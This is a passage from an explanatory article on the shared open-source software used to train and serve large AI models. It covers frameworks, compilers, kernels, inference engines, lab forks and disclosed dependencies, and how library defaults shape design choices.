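# Shared open-source software for training and serving large AI models

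## The software used to train and serve a large model

Shared AI infrastructure software is the publicly available code that most developers of large AI models use to train their models and run them for users. It includes PyTorch and JAX, the two programming libraries used to write most of these models. It also includes libraries that spread a training run over thousands of chips, small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip, and engines that generate a finished model's answers. Nearly all of it is open source, so developers can read it, use it as it is, or keep a private, modified copy.

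When many developers depend on the same code, one mistake in it can end up in many models. But more people also notice and fix its faults, so the shared version may well be more reliable than what one company would write. Weighing these two effects requires some knowledge of what the software does, because a mistake in the program that splits up text has different consequences from a mistake in the code that adjusts the model. Public documentation of the shared projects is a fairly good guide to the software used by academic groups and developers who release their models. It is a weaker guide to the software used by closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish little about the private code they add.

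### Weights and tokens

A large language model consists of a description of a long calculation and a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that the calculation uses. Training changes the weights until the calculation gives useful results. Serving, also called inference, runs the calculation on what a user types, without changing the weights.

The calculation works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A served model needs the same tokenizer it had in training, because the weights no longer fit the input if the numbering or the cutting rules change. For each position in the text, the model then estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

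### From model code down to the chip

A researcher writes the model in Python with a framework, a library that supplies operations such as matrix multiplication and computes the gradients used to adjust the weights during training. Python is too slow for the arithmetic, so frameworks and engines use it to control the order of operations and run the calculations in compiled code on the chip. The blog post *Crossing the Boundary* explains this division for the engine vLLM.

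The largest models do not fit on one chip, so a distributed-training library splits the run over many. NVIDIA's library is Megatron-LM, whose reusable part is called Megatron Core. It can divide the work in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, and data passes from one chip to the next. Expert parallelism distributes the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. Developers usually combine these methods with data parallelism, where several copies of the model process different texts. DeepSpeed, a library from Microsoft, is best known for saving memory in data parallelism by dividing the weights, gradients and other training state among the copies, so that no chip has to store everything.

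Frameworks often rely on a compiler, which translates the model's operations into code for a particular chip and merges small operations into larger ones. JAX always uses a compiler called XLA. According to Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX*, XLA first converts the program into a hardware-independent form, in which it merges operations and plans memory use. It then produces machine code for a GPU, a CPU or a TPU (Google's own AI chip). PyTorch can run operations one at a time without a compiler, or users can turn on its compiler, Inductor.

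The chip runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as attention, in which the calculation for one token draws on the other tokens in the text. Engineers write some kernels by hand, including FlashAttention, and compilers generate others. One compiler, Inductor, produces many of its kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programs. PyTorch (2026) added another source of matrix-multiplication kernels in version 2.14. Inductor times these against the Triton kernels and PyTorch's built-in ones, then picks the fastest. The same line of model code can therefore use different kernels on different chips or software versions.

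Google Cloud presents JAX's reliance on a compiler as an advantage, because developers can use a new model design without waiting for someone to write kernels for it. JAX differs from PyTorch only in degree in this respect, since Google's own stack also includes Pallas, a language for writing kernels by hand, and Tokamax, a collection of such kernels for attention and other operations.

A communication library, usually NCCL on NVIDIA hardware, moves numbers between chips and combines them. The lowest layer consists of the chip maker's drivers and libraries, such as NVIDIA's CUDA and cuDNN.

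A single download can hold most of these layers. NVIDIA's *Software Component Versions* lists the contents of its training package 26.06: PyTorch 2.12, Megatron Core 0.18.0, the kernel library Transformer Engine, CUDA, cuDNN, the inference engine vLLM 0.20.1 and Hugging Face's Transformers 5.8.1. A team that installs the package gets the versions NVIDIA has chosen.

Hardware limits the choice of software. *AXLearn* (Zhou, 2026), which presents Apple's training system, lists Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed as running only on GPUs. MaxText, Google's reference training code for JAX, runs on GPUs and TPUs. Apple built AXLearn on JAX and XLA so that one codebase could run on GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

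PyTorch and JAX can also rely on the same compiler, XLA. Google now offers TorchTPU, which makes a TPU available as an ordinary PyTorch device. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, PyTorch's compiler captures the model's operations, TorchTPU converts them into XLA's input format, and XLA produces the TPU program. A fault in XLA could therefore affect a PyTorch user who has never used JAX.

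### One training step

Suppose a developer trains on 16 chips, each with its own copy of the model, and wants to change the weights once for every 512 texts, called a batch. Each chip must then process 32 texts per batch. If it has memory for only four at a time, it processes them in eight groups of four, called micro-batches.

The tokenizer has usually converted the texts into token numbers beforehand. In the forward pass the chip runs the model on a micro-batch and obtains, at each position, the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss for that token is −log p. The quantity log p, the log probability, is zero when the model was certain and right, about −0.7 when p is one half and about −4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.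 The loss for the batch is the average over all the tokens that count:

L = −(1/N) × (sum of log p over every counted token in the batch)

Here N is the number of those tokens.

In the backward pass, the framework works back through the recorded calculation to compute the gradient. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. To reduce the loss, training should lower weights with positive gradients and raise those with negative ones.

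Gradient accumulation keeps the weights fixed until the whole batch is done. The program sets a store of gradients to zero, then runs the forward and backward pass on each micro-batch in turn and adds the resulting gradient to the store. After the eighth micro-batch, it uses the total to update the weights. The gradient of a sum equals the sum of the gradients, so the total matches what a single pass over the batch would have given, apart from rounding. This holds only if every micro-batch's loss is divided by the same number, N for the whole batch. Dividing each loss by its own micro-batch's token count gives too much influence to the tokens in short micro-batches.

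Small differences in the order of these operations also matter. Google Cloud publishes a JAX program and a PyTorch program for training with gradient accumulation that differ in this order, although it labels them as the same. The JAX version lists gradient clipping (a cap on the gradient's overall size), then the update rule, then accumulation, so it clips the gradient and computes an update for every micro-batch, then adds up the updates. The PyTorch version adds up the raw gradients and clips them once at the end. Both programs run without an error message, but they would train a model somewhat differently.

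Once the chips finish accumulating gradients, NCCL or its equivalent performs an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all chips and gives every chip the total. If the run uses tensor or pipeline parallelism, the chips also exchange intermediate results throughout the forward and backward passes.

The optimizer comes last. It is the rule that turns the gradient into a change to the weights. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. Adam, a very common optimizer, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each change. Google Cloud's reason for taking optimizers from a shared library, Optax, is that a bug in an optimizer produces a worse model and the cause is hard to diagnose. The training run continues, the loss may still fall, and the developer has no correct run to compare it with.

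### Number formats and rounding

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only certain values and must round all others to the nearest one. The exponent bits set how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits set how finely spaced the available values are.

| Format | Size | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
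| FP32 | 4 bytes | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 2 bytes | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.008 |
| FP16 | 2 bytes | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.001 |

BF16 covers almost the same range as FP32 in half the memory, but with much larger gaps between the values it can represent. FP16's gaps are eight times smaller than BF16's, but its range is narrower, so large values overflow and very small gradients round to zero. Developers who train in FP16 therefore often multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. Developers commonly multiply matrices in BF16 and keep long sums and the optimizer state in FP32. Newer chips also support eight-bit and even four-bit formats.

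Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the answer. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, but that lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the two 1s are added first, and their sum is then added to 256, the result is 258. The same thing happens in FP32, but only with much larger numbers or much smaller differences.

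A GPU kernel adds up a long list of numbers by splitting it among many threads, which compute partial sums, and then combining those sums. The split can depend on the chip, the batch size, the kernel version and the number of chips in the run, so two correct programs can round differently and disagree in their last digits. A tester who compares two implementations therefore has to allow some difference between them, and a small but real error can be mistaken for a rounding difference.

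Framework developers have been paying more attention to determinism, which means getting the same result on every run. PyTorch (2026) explained in the announcement of version 2.10 that determinism had become more important as more developers use reinforcement learning across many machines. Version 2.13 gave one of PyTorch's attention functions a deterministic backward pass on NVIDIA GPUs. Frameworks also change their basic mathematical functions. JAX's *Change log* for version 0.11.2 (September 2026) lists a more accurate base-2 logarithm and a correction to the derivatives of another function near zero, where rounding had destroyed most of the accuracy. Upgrading a framework can therefore change a model's results slightly even if the model's developer has not changed any code.

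### One served request

An inference engine loads a trained model and runs it to produce output. *Inside vLLM* (Gordić, 2025) traces a request through the August 2025 code of vLLM, one of the two leading open engines.

For a chat request, the software first joins the instructions, the earlier messages and the new question into a single text, following a pattern called the chat template. The engine has to reproduce this template correctly, and Baseten, a company that sells inference services, points out that it differs subtly from model to model. The tokenizer then converts the text into token numbers, and the request enters a queue. A scheduler selects the requests for the next pass through the model, starting with those already in progress.

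The first pass, prefill, processes the whole prompt. In each attention layer, every token yields a key and a value, which are lists of numbers used to process later tokens. The engine saves them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and much of an engine's code manages this memory. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt occupies two blocks. Gordić gives the size of a block in one layer as 2 × 16 × number of key-value heads × head size × bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B, which has 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 80 layers, this is about 65 kilobytes per block in each layer with BF16 numbers. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 33 gigabytes across all 80 layers.

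After prefill comes decode. Each further pass processes only the newest token and reads everything earlier from the cache.

At the end of a pass the model has produced one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The engine converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Gordić's example uses a temperature of 0.8 and a "top-p" of 0.95, so the engine keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. It then draws one token at random according to the remaining probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the next decode pass. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Because each token becomes input for the next, a rounding difference that changes one token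 can change the rest of the answer.

The engine handles many users' requests in the same pass to keep the chip busy. vLLM joins them end to end into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to confine attention to each request's own tokens. New requests can join after any pass, so the batch size keeps changing, which changes how kernels split their sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. The release notes for vLLM's *v0.29.0* list faster kernels for batch invariance, an optional mode that prevents this.

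Engines also take part in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. An engine such as vLLM typically generates the answers, and the training software then computes its own log probabilities for the same tokens. The two sides often run separate implementations of the same model. Megatron Core, for instance, has its own code for a model design that also exists in Hugging Face's Transformers, and NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge tool converts saved weights between the two in either direction. vLLM also has its own versions of many models, but it has started to replace some of them with the Transformers code, which it has used to serve Olmo3, FlexOlmo and two Hunyuan models since version 0.29.0. This removes one possible source of disagreement between vLLM and Transformers, but makes more of vLLM's output depend on Transformers.

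### The main projects

| Project | Origin | Job | Main dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Facebook (now Meta), 2016–17 | Framework | CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL on NVIDIA chips; Triton for compiled code |
| JAX with XLA | Google; JAX dates from 2018 | Framework with its compiler | Chip makers' libraries, such as CUDA and cuDNN |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA, 2019 | Distributed-training library | PyTorch, Transformer Engine, NCCL |
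| DeepSpeed | Microsoft, 2020 | Distributed-training library, known for saving memory | PyTorch, NCCL |
| FlashAttention | Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford, 2022 | Fast attention kernels | CUDA, PyTorch |
| Triton | Philippe Tillet at Harvard, 2019; later OpenAI | Language and compiler for GPU kernels | LLVM, a general compiler toolkit |
| vLLM | University of California, Berkeley, 2023 | Inference engine | PyTorch, Transformers, FlashInfer, Triton |
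| SGLang | Researchers around the non-profit LMSYS, 2023–24 | Inference engine | PyTorch, Transformers, FlashInfer, FlashAttention |
| Transformers | Hugging Face, 2018 | Library of model designs, with tools to load and train them | PyTorch, Hugging Face tokenizers |
| SentencePiece | Google, 2018 | Tokenizer library that can also build a vocabulary from raw text | None of the other projects |
| tiktoken | OpenAI, 2022 | Fast tokenizer for OpenAI's vocabularies | None of the other projects |
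| Hugging Face tokenizers | Hugging Face, 2019–20 | Tokenizer library that Transformers uses | None of the other projects |

Most of these projects change quickly. PyTorch 2.14 came out on 2 September 2026 with 2,995 code changes from 487 contributors since the previous version. JAX 0.11.2 followed on 17 September, and NVIDIA's *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026) came out on 19 November. DeepSpeed had six releases in the first quarter of the year, according to *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* by the PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts DeepSpeed and vLLM alongside PyTorch. Transformers is in its fifth major version. FlashAttention is in its fourth generation, which PyTorch (2026) built into one of its attention functions in March, so a developer may run FlashAttention without having installed it.

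vLLM's 0.29.0 contains 594 changes from 277 contributors and makes a rewritten version of the component that runs the model the default for all models. The engine also depends less rigidly on PyTorch than it used to: vLLM (2026) announced in November that its compiled code for NVIDIA chips now uses a stable interface, so that users can move to a compatible newer PyTorch without rebuilding vLLM. SGLang had more than 1,700 contributors by July, as LMSYS (2026) reported, and can run on TPUs through a version based on JAX. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* page shows it adding Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash in early November.

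vLLM and SGLang compete for the same users, yet they have a good deal of code in common underneath. The package in NVIDIA's *SGLang Release 26.06* combines SGLang with PyTorch, Transformers, FlashInfer (a library of kernels for inference) and XGrammar, which restricts a model's output to a required format such as valid JSON. vLLM uses all four as well. A developer who switches from one engine to the other because of a fault in FlashInfer may meet the same fault again.

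## How far AI labs run the same code

Two labs that say they use vLLM may run code with little in common. One may install every new release, while the other may have copied the project years ago and rewritten most of it. A bug in vLLM could therefore affect both labs, only one, or neither.

### Degrees of dependence

Upstream is the original public project, and a fork is a copy that someone develops separately. Pinning a version means specifying its number so that the code stays the same until the lab decides to upgrade.

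| How the lab uses the code | Does an upstream fault reach the lab? | Does an upstream fix reach the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Same package, same version | Yes, if the lab uses the affected feature | Yes, with the next upgrade |
| Older, pinned version | Only if that version already had the fault | Only when the lab moves to a newer version |
| Fork | Only if the fault was there at the last merge from upstream, in code the lab has not rewritten | Only if the lab merges the fix or writes its own |
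| Copied file | Only if the file had the fault when the lab copied it | Only if someone copies the fix by hand |
| Shared compiler or kernel library under different model code | Yes, if the fault is in the shared layer and the lab's model triggers it | Yes, when the lab upgrades the shared layer |
| Separate implementation of the same mathematics | Not a coding mistake, but possibly a mistake in the published formula | No, the lab has to check its own code |

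A lab that uses a pinned version, a fork or copied files usually has a fault if it last took the affected code from upstream after the fault entered and before the maintainers fixed it. Suppose a fault enters in March and the maintainers fix it in September. A lab that copied the code in June has the fault and keeps it until someone there notices. A lab that copied the code in October does not have it, and neither does one that copied it in February, so older code is not always worse than newer code.

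Copied code is the hardest to track. A package manager records which version of PyTorch a lab has installed, but not a function that an engineer pasted from PyTorch into the lab's own code. Developers of inference engines have copied unsafe code from one another in this way. Some projects encourage copying. *AXLearn* (Lee, Gunter, Lan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the design of Google's MaxText leads users to fork and modify it rather than reuse its parts.

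Dependence also varies between components. The same lab may use PyTorch unmodified, keep its own fork of vLLM and copy in an attention kernel from elsewhere. A fault in the code can do harm only if the lab runs the faulty part, which may require a particular feature, chip or number format.

### An old fork and a shared compiler

Suppose a lab forked an inference engine in December 2024 and has merged nothing since. If the scheduler had a bug then and upstream fixed it in 2025, the lab still has the bug unless its engineers rewrote that part. The lab doesn't get bugs introduced into upstream's scheduler in 2026. But the fork still needs PyTorch, and perhaps FlashInfer, which the lab installs as ordinary packages. When the lab upgrades either one, it gets any new bugs in that release. And if it copies upstream's 2026 files for a new attention method, it also gets any bugs in those files.

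Other forks stay very close to upstream. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes a fork of TorchTitan, the PyTorch project's own training library, which Argonne maintains because its supercomputer uses Intel chips. Argonne merged upstream's changes 46 times in seven weeks. Before accepting each update, its engineers run 50 training steps in a deterministic mode and compare the loss, gradient size and peak memory use with a stored baseline. If anything differs, even in the last bit, they search for the change responsible before they accept the update.

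Both cases count as forks, but Argonne receives most upstream faults and fixes within days, while the lab with the old fork may never receive them. The date of the last merge is therefore more informative than the word "fork". Argonne's test can catch an update that changes the results, but not a fault that was already in the baseline. A correct fix that changes the results would also fail the comparison, and someone would have to work out that the new numbers were correct.

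Suppose that two labs share only the compiler XLA, with one writing its models in JAX and the other in PyTorch through TorchTPU. A mistake in XLA's hardware-independent stage could affect both labs, even if one trained on GPUs and the other on TPUs. A mistake in the stage that produces TPU code could affect only TPU users. In either case, a lab is affected only if its model contains the pattern of operations that XLA translates wrongly. Only one lab might get wrong results, or both might see such different symptoms that they never learn they have the same fault. A lab could also avoid the fault by luck if it had already replaced the affected operation with its own kernel.

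A shared compiler can cause a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail from one cause. Any given fault is probably less likely to hit both labs than if they ran the same version of the same engine.

### What labs have disclosed

Developers who release their weights often describe their software in technical reports, while much of the public information about closed labs comes from talks and outside reporting. In the table, "not stated" means that the evidence in that row does not cover the point.

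| Lab | Evidence | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own statements, 2025–26 | Own system on PyTorch, with many of its own kernels | Heavily changed fork of vLLM |
| Z.ai | Its own reports, 2025–26 | Megatron, with SGLang generating answers for reinforcement learning | Not stated |
| Mistral | Its own engineering post, January 2026 | Not stated | vLLM |
| ByteDance | Conference paper with its own staff among the authors, July 2026 | PyTorch, DeepSpeed, Megatron and internal software | Not stated |
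| Apple | Its own paper and slides, 2025–26 | AXLearn on JAX and XLA | AXLearn can do it, but use in products not stated |
| OpenAI | Accounts of a company talk about GPT-4.5 | Mostly Triton kernels, with some PyTorch operations | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Outside reporting, 2025 | Not stated | Custom engine on Trainium; JAX |
| Amazon | Outside reporting, December 2025 | Not stated | Private vLLM fork for some hosted models |
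| xAI | Its public code for Grok-1 | JAX for Grok-1 | Not stated |

### DeepSeek's fork of vLLM

In April 2025, *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine* (DeepSeek, 2025) stated that DeepSeek's training framework relied on PyTorch and that its inference engine was built on vLLM. DeepSeek had considered releasing the whole engine but saw several obstacles. The code came from an early fork of vLLM that was by then more than a year old. Its structure still resembled vLLM's, but DeepSeek had customised it so heavily for its own models that other people would have found it hard to extend. The engine also depended on the company's internal infrastructure. Since vLLM dates from 2023, DeepSeek must have made the fork in that year or early in 2024.

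DeepSeek's inference engine and vLLM have grown further apart since. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an inference system that largely carries over from the previous generation but manages the key-value cache differently. The model compresses the cache by different amounts in different layers and keeps recent tokens uncompressed. This breaks the basic assumptions of PagedAttention, vLLM's system of equal-sized cache blocks, so DeepSeek designed its own cache layout. A new fault in vLLM's cache code is therefore unlikely to affect DeepSeek's own service. Older faults elsewhere in the engine might remain, since it is unclear how much of the original code DeepSeek still uses.

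DeepSeek has also replaced much of the underlying software. It replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, with its own DeepGEMM because cuBLAS cannot guarantee that a token gets exactly the same result wherever it sits in a batch. DeepSeek-V4's design would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, but DeepSeek replaced most of them with larger kernels written in TileLang, a public kernel language. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), most layers need only 15 kernels to process a prompt and 11 to produce each new token. These kernels come from DeepGEMM and other named libraries, such as FlashMLA.

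DeepSeek still depends on public code. Its training system uses TorchFX, a PyTorch tool that records a model's calculations, to decide which results to recompute in the backward pass. A fault in TileLang's compiler could affect DeepSeek along with TileLang's other users. DeepSeek's own DeepGEMM is also public, so a fault in it can spread to other developers who adopt it.

DeepSeek also uses some of the same methods as other labs, but not necessarily the same code. For example, it uses ZeRO, the technique DeepSpeed uses to save memory. The usual version of ZeRO can split a matrix into pieces, but DeepSeek uses the Muon optimizer, which needs the whole gradient matrix, so it developed a different way to assign matrices to chips. This redesign suggests that DeepSeek wrote the code itself, in which case a bug in DeepSpeed would not affect it.

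### Labs closer to the public versions

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, combines public components. For *GLM-4.5* (2025) it built slime, an open-source system for reinforcement learning in which Megatron trains the model and SGLang generates the answers. Z.ai kept slime for *GLM-5* (2026), using its customisation options instead of making a separate fork for each kind of task. Having fewer copies to update makes it easier to adopt upstream fixes, but a fault in Megatron or SGLang could affect many kinds of training at once.

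*K2-V2* (2025), an openly documented model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, was also trained with Megatron. Its developers used Megatron Core with NVIDIA's Transformer Engine and added their own tool to detect hardware and system faults and restart the run. Moonshot used Megatron with vLLM for the reinforcement learning of Kimi k1.5 (January 2025). Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes the PyTorch code that trains its Olmo models, so outsiders can inspect it directly.

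In *Heaps do lie*, Felardos (2026) describes Mistral's tests of vLLM for serving Mistral Medium 3.1, a model whose weights the company does not release. Memory use rose by 400 megabytes a minute, enough to exhaust the machine within hours, but only when separate copies of vLLM processed the prompt and generated the answer. vLLM moved the key-value cache between the two copies with a library called NIXL, which relied on a communication library called UCX. UCX caused the leak by keeping memory it should have released.

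The Mistral team reported the problem to the vLLM project before finding the cause, and learned that others had seen it too. The team then added a workaround to the public version of vLLM. Felardos does not say whether Mistral had made private changes to its engine, but it was evidently close enough to the public version for both the fault and the fix to apply to other users. An inventory that listed only "vLLM" would have missed UCX, which is two steps further down the dependency chain.

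### Companies with their own systems

A large company can rely on shared code to different degrees at once. ByteDance trains models with PyTorch, DeepSpeed, Megatron and internal software, according to *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a debugging tool that ByteDance uses in production. The tool compares two training runs and finds the earliest operation at which their numbers differ. ByteDance's engineers could make runs agree bit for bit even when one used DeepSpeed and the other a custom system, as long as both performed the same model calculation.

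The tool also exposed disagreements between libraries. Megatron and FSDP, PyTorch's built-in method of dividing a model among chips, followed different rules about which tokens to leave out of the loss. ByteDance can thus check its two training systems against each other, which a lab with only one cannot do. But the systems are probably less independent than they look, because exact agreement requires the same rounding, which usually means both call the same kernels or add numbers in the same order. If a shared kernel gave the same wrong answer in both runs, the comparison would not detect the error.

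Apple's own training system, AXLearn, is built on the open-source JAX and XLA, including GSPMD, the part of XLA that divides a calculation among chips. By 2025, hundreds of Apple engineers had trained thousands of models with AXLearn, and Apple Intelligence runs on top of it, according to Apple's slides from 2026. The same configuration of Llama 2 70B can train on NVIDIA's H100, Google's TPU v5p and Amazon's Trainium2 with only the arrangement of chips changed, according to the same slides.

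AXLearn replaces the attention layer with a different custom kernel on each kind of chip. A fault in one of these kernels would affect only runs on that kind of chip, while a fault in XLA's common stage could affect runs on every kind. Apple has also brought in modules from Hugging Face, Flax (a library of model parts for JAX) and Optax.

Apple found that AXLearn could also serve models, although it had not designed the system for fast serving. Running Llama 2 7B on TPUs, AXLearn produced 2.8 times as many tokens per second as vLLM. Apple can therefore do without a separate serving engine, at least on TPUs.

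Developers of new training systems rarely write a new framework. Lee and colleagues compare AXLearn with nine other systems for training large models. Of the ten, five run on PyTorch and five on JAX.

### Closed labs

Glenn's Digital Garden's *GPT-4.5* reproduces remarks from a talk by OpenAI staff about training GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. One speaker said that the company mostly used Triton kernels and fell back on PyTorch operations in corner cases where speed mattered little. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary, quotes the speakers as tracing a rare bug at OpenAI to a simple summation in upstream PyTorch. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function as torch.sum and describes the problem as a fallback issue.

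The two details are consistent because OpenAI used its own kernels for most of the work and the faulty public operation only occasionally. OpenAI's engineers thought that most PyTorch users would never run the faulty code path. Fixing the fault cleared up several symptoms that had looked like separate bugs. This is good evidence that upstream faults can reach a closed frontier lab, but it concerns one model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and it doesn't show what software serves ChatGPT.

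Evidence on Anthropic and Amazon is less direct. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) report in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that Anthropic runs a custom inference engine on Trainium, with kernels it writes itself in NKI, Amazon's kernel language. Amazon reportedly runs a private fork of vLLM for some other models, including DeepSeek and Qwen models, on Bedrock, its service for hosted models.

Anthropic has its own engine but still relies on shared code. Amazon's compiler translates the NKI kernels, so a fault in the compiler could affect Anthropic and any other customer who uses NKI. Glenn's Digital Garden lists Anthropic as having disclosed that it uses JAX for inference. A fault in XLA affected some of Claude's answers in 2025. The same list includes xAI, which used JAX to train Grok-1. That model is several generations old, so it is weak evidence about xAI's current software.

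Google says it trained Gemini with JAX. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 with a fork of NVIDIA's NCCL. Maintaining a public project is weaker evidence of using it than a disclosure of how a model was trained. Google develops JAX and NVIDIA develops Megatron-LM, but each can run an internal version different from the one it publishes.

Job advertisements are another possible source, since companies tend to name the tools they want applicants to know. In a 2026 survey of advertisements for data-platform jobs, Glenn's Digital Garden found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all named Spark, which processes large datasets, and Kafka, which moves streams of data between programs. These companies evidently share some public software for handling data, but the advertisements contain little information about how the labs train or serve models.

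### The same model on other companies' software

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can serve it with software they choose. The cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM to serve DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 397B, according to vLLM. DeepSeek has its own engine, so two people who use DeepSeek V3.2 through different companies may get answers from the same weights but different code. A fault in the current version of vLLM could affect DigitalOcean's customers but not DeepSeek's. One public speed ranking covered 12 companies that host Qwen 3.5 397B.

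Z.ai's models are in a similar position. Slime used SGLang to generate answers in training, but vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes how the company DaoCloud serves GLM-5.2 with vLLM on 24 NVIDIA chips, using a version of the model with four-bit weights. When an open-weight model behaves strangely, the cause may therefore lie in software that its developer never used, so knowing what software a lab runs is enough only for models that nobody else serves.

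### Stars, downloads and adopter lists

Popularity figures are much easier to find than any of this. GitHub, the website that hosts the code for most of these projects, lets users give a project a star without running it. In *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026) compared stars with a more direct measure of use. For each of five serving projects, they counted the public repositories, or code collections, whose Python code contained statements that load it.

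| Project | GitHub stars, November 2025 | Repositories found | Repositories after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 56,300 | 7,057 | 1,821 |
| SGLang | 17,200 | 315 | 54 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 13,200 | 70 | 15 |
| LMDeploy | 6,900 | 463 | 45 |
| FlashInfer | 3,600 | 371 | 52 |

The filter removed projects that were little known or inactive, had a single contributor, or had fewer than 100 recorded changes. vLLM had about three times as many stars as SGLang, but 34 times as many repositories that passed the filter. The filter also changed the order of the smaller projects, moving SGLang from fourth place to second.

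Even the filtered count can miss dependence on an engine, because developers often run the engine as a separate server and send it requests over a network, so their own code never loads it. The count also understates dependence on FlashInfer, because vLLM and SGLang both use it and a developer can depend on it without mentioning it. Majidi and colleagues found that FlashInfer was the project most likely to appear alongside another of the five, which fits its role as a supporting library.

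The study covers only public code in one language, so it could include Z.ai's slime but not a closed lab's private code. It gives a small public project the same weight as a service with millions of users.

Download counts, by contrast, include too much. Automated tests may install the same package thousands of times a day, while a large lab may download it once and distribute it internally. Anyone who installs NVIDIA's training package also gets vLLM, even if they never use it.

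Lists of adopters name organisations, but not the versions they run or the products that use them. ByteDance could accurately appear on the lists for PyTorch, DeepSpeed and Megatron. Amazon could appear on vLLM's, even though its reported fork may lack vLLM's latest fixes. Measuring dependence properly would require knowing the exact versions each lab has installed and when it last updated each fork.

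## How shared software sets default design choices

Two labs that use none of the same code can still build very similar models, because public software makes some designs much easier to build and run than others. This happens in four ways. Libraries come with preset values that many users never change. Only some designs have fast kernels. Developers who release a model's weights want Transformers and vLLM to load the model on release day, which is easier if it resembles earlier ones. Developers also reuse finished parts, such as another lab's vocabulary, along with the choices that went into them.

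Most of the evidence concerns open-weight developers and academic researchers. A closed lab that serves its models on its own engine does not need vLLM to support them at release, but it may start from the same published settings and kernels.

### Preset values

The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages, and a constant for each sets how much of it carries over to the next step. PyTorch sets these constants by default to 0.9 and 0.999, the values Adam's inventors suggested in 2014. The averages then cover roughly the last 10 and the last 1,000 steps. Developers of large models often use 0.95 for the second constant, which shortens that average to about 20 steps. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, Meta for Llama and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3. Since 0.95 is not PyTorch's default, models that share it probably do so because of published training recipes rather than the library.

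Training starts from random weights, and libraries set a default for how widely they vary. For a layer with n inputs, PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.009 when n is 4,096. For Llama-style models, the Transformers library uses a standard deviation of 0.02 regardless of the number of inputs. OpenAI had already used that value for GPT-2. With default settings, a layer with 4,096 inputs therefore starts with more than twice the spread in Transformers that it has in PyTorch. DeepSeek chose a standard deviation of 0.006 for DeepSeek-V3.

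Few large developers keep PyTorch's default number format for weights, FP32, because the extra memory use is obvious. A poor optimizer constant, like an optimizer bug, is harder to notice, so defaults of that kind probably last longest.

Compilers also set defaults. Many offer a fast-math mode, which speeds up arithmetic by using approximations. TileLang, the kernel language that DeepSeek uses, leaves this mode off by default, so programmers have to request each approximation by name. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, TileLang kernels remain competitive in speed with the mode off.

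A library can also favour a design through the way it divides up work. DeepSpeed's ZeRO suits optimizers such as AdamW, which updates each number in a matrix separately. DeepSeek had to adapt ZeRO for Muon, which needs the whole matrix to compute an update. The padding in the adapted scheme typically adds less than 10% to memory use, so switching from AdamW mainly took engineering time, which a smaller group might not have had.

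### FlashAttention step by step

The effect of speed is easiest to see in attention. Each attention layer runs several versions of the calculation side by side, called heads. Within a head, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. The score for a pair of tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √d. Softmax, the formula that also turns logits into probabilities, converts a token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the weighted average of the values:

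S = QKᵀ/√d,  P = softmax(S),  O = PV

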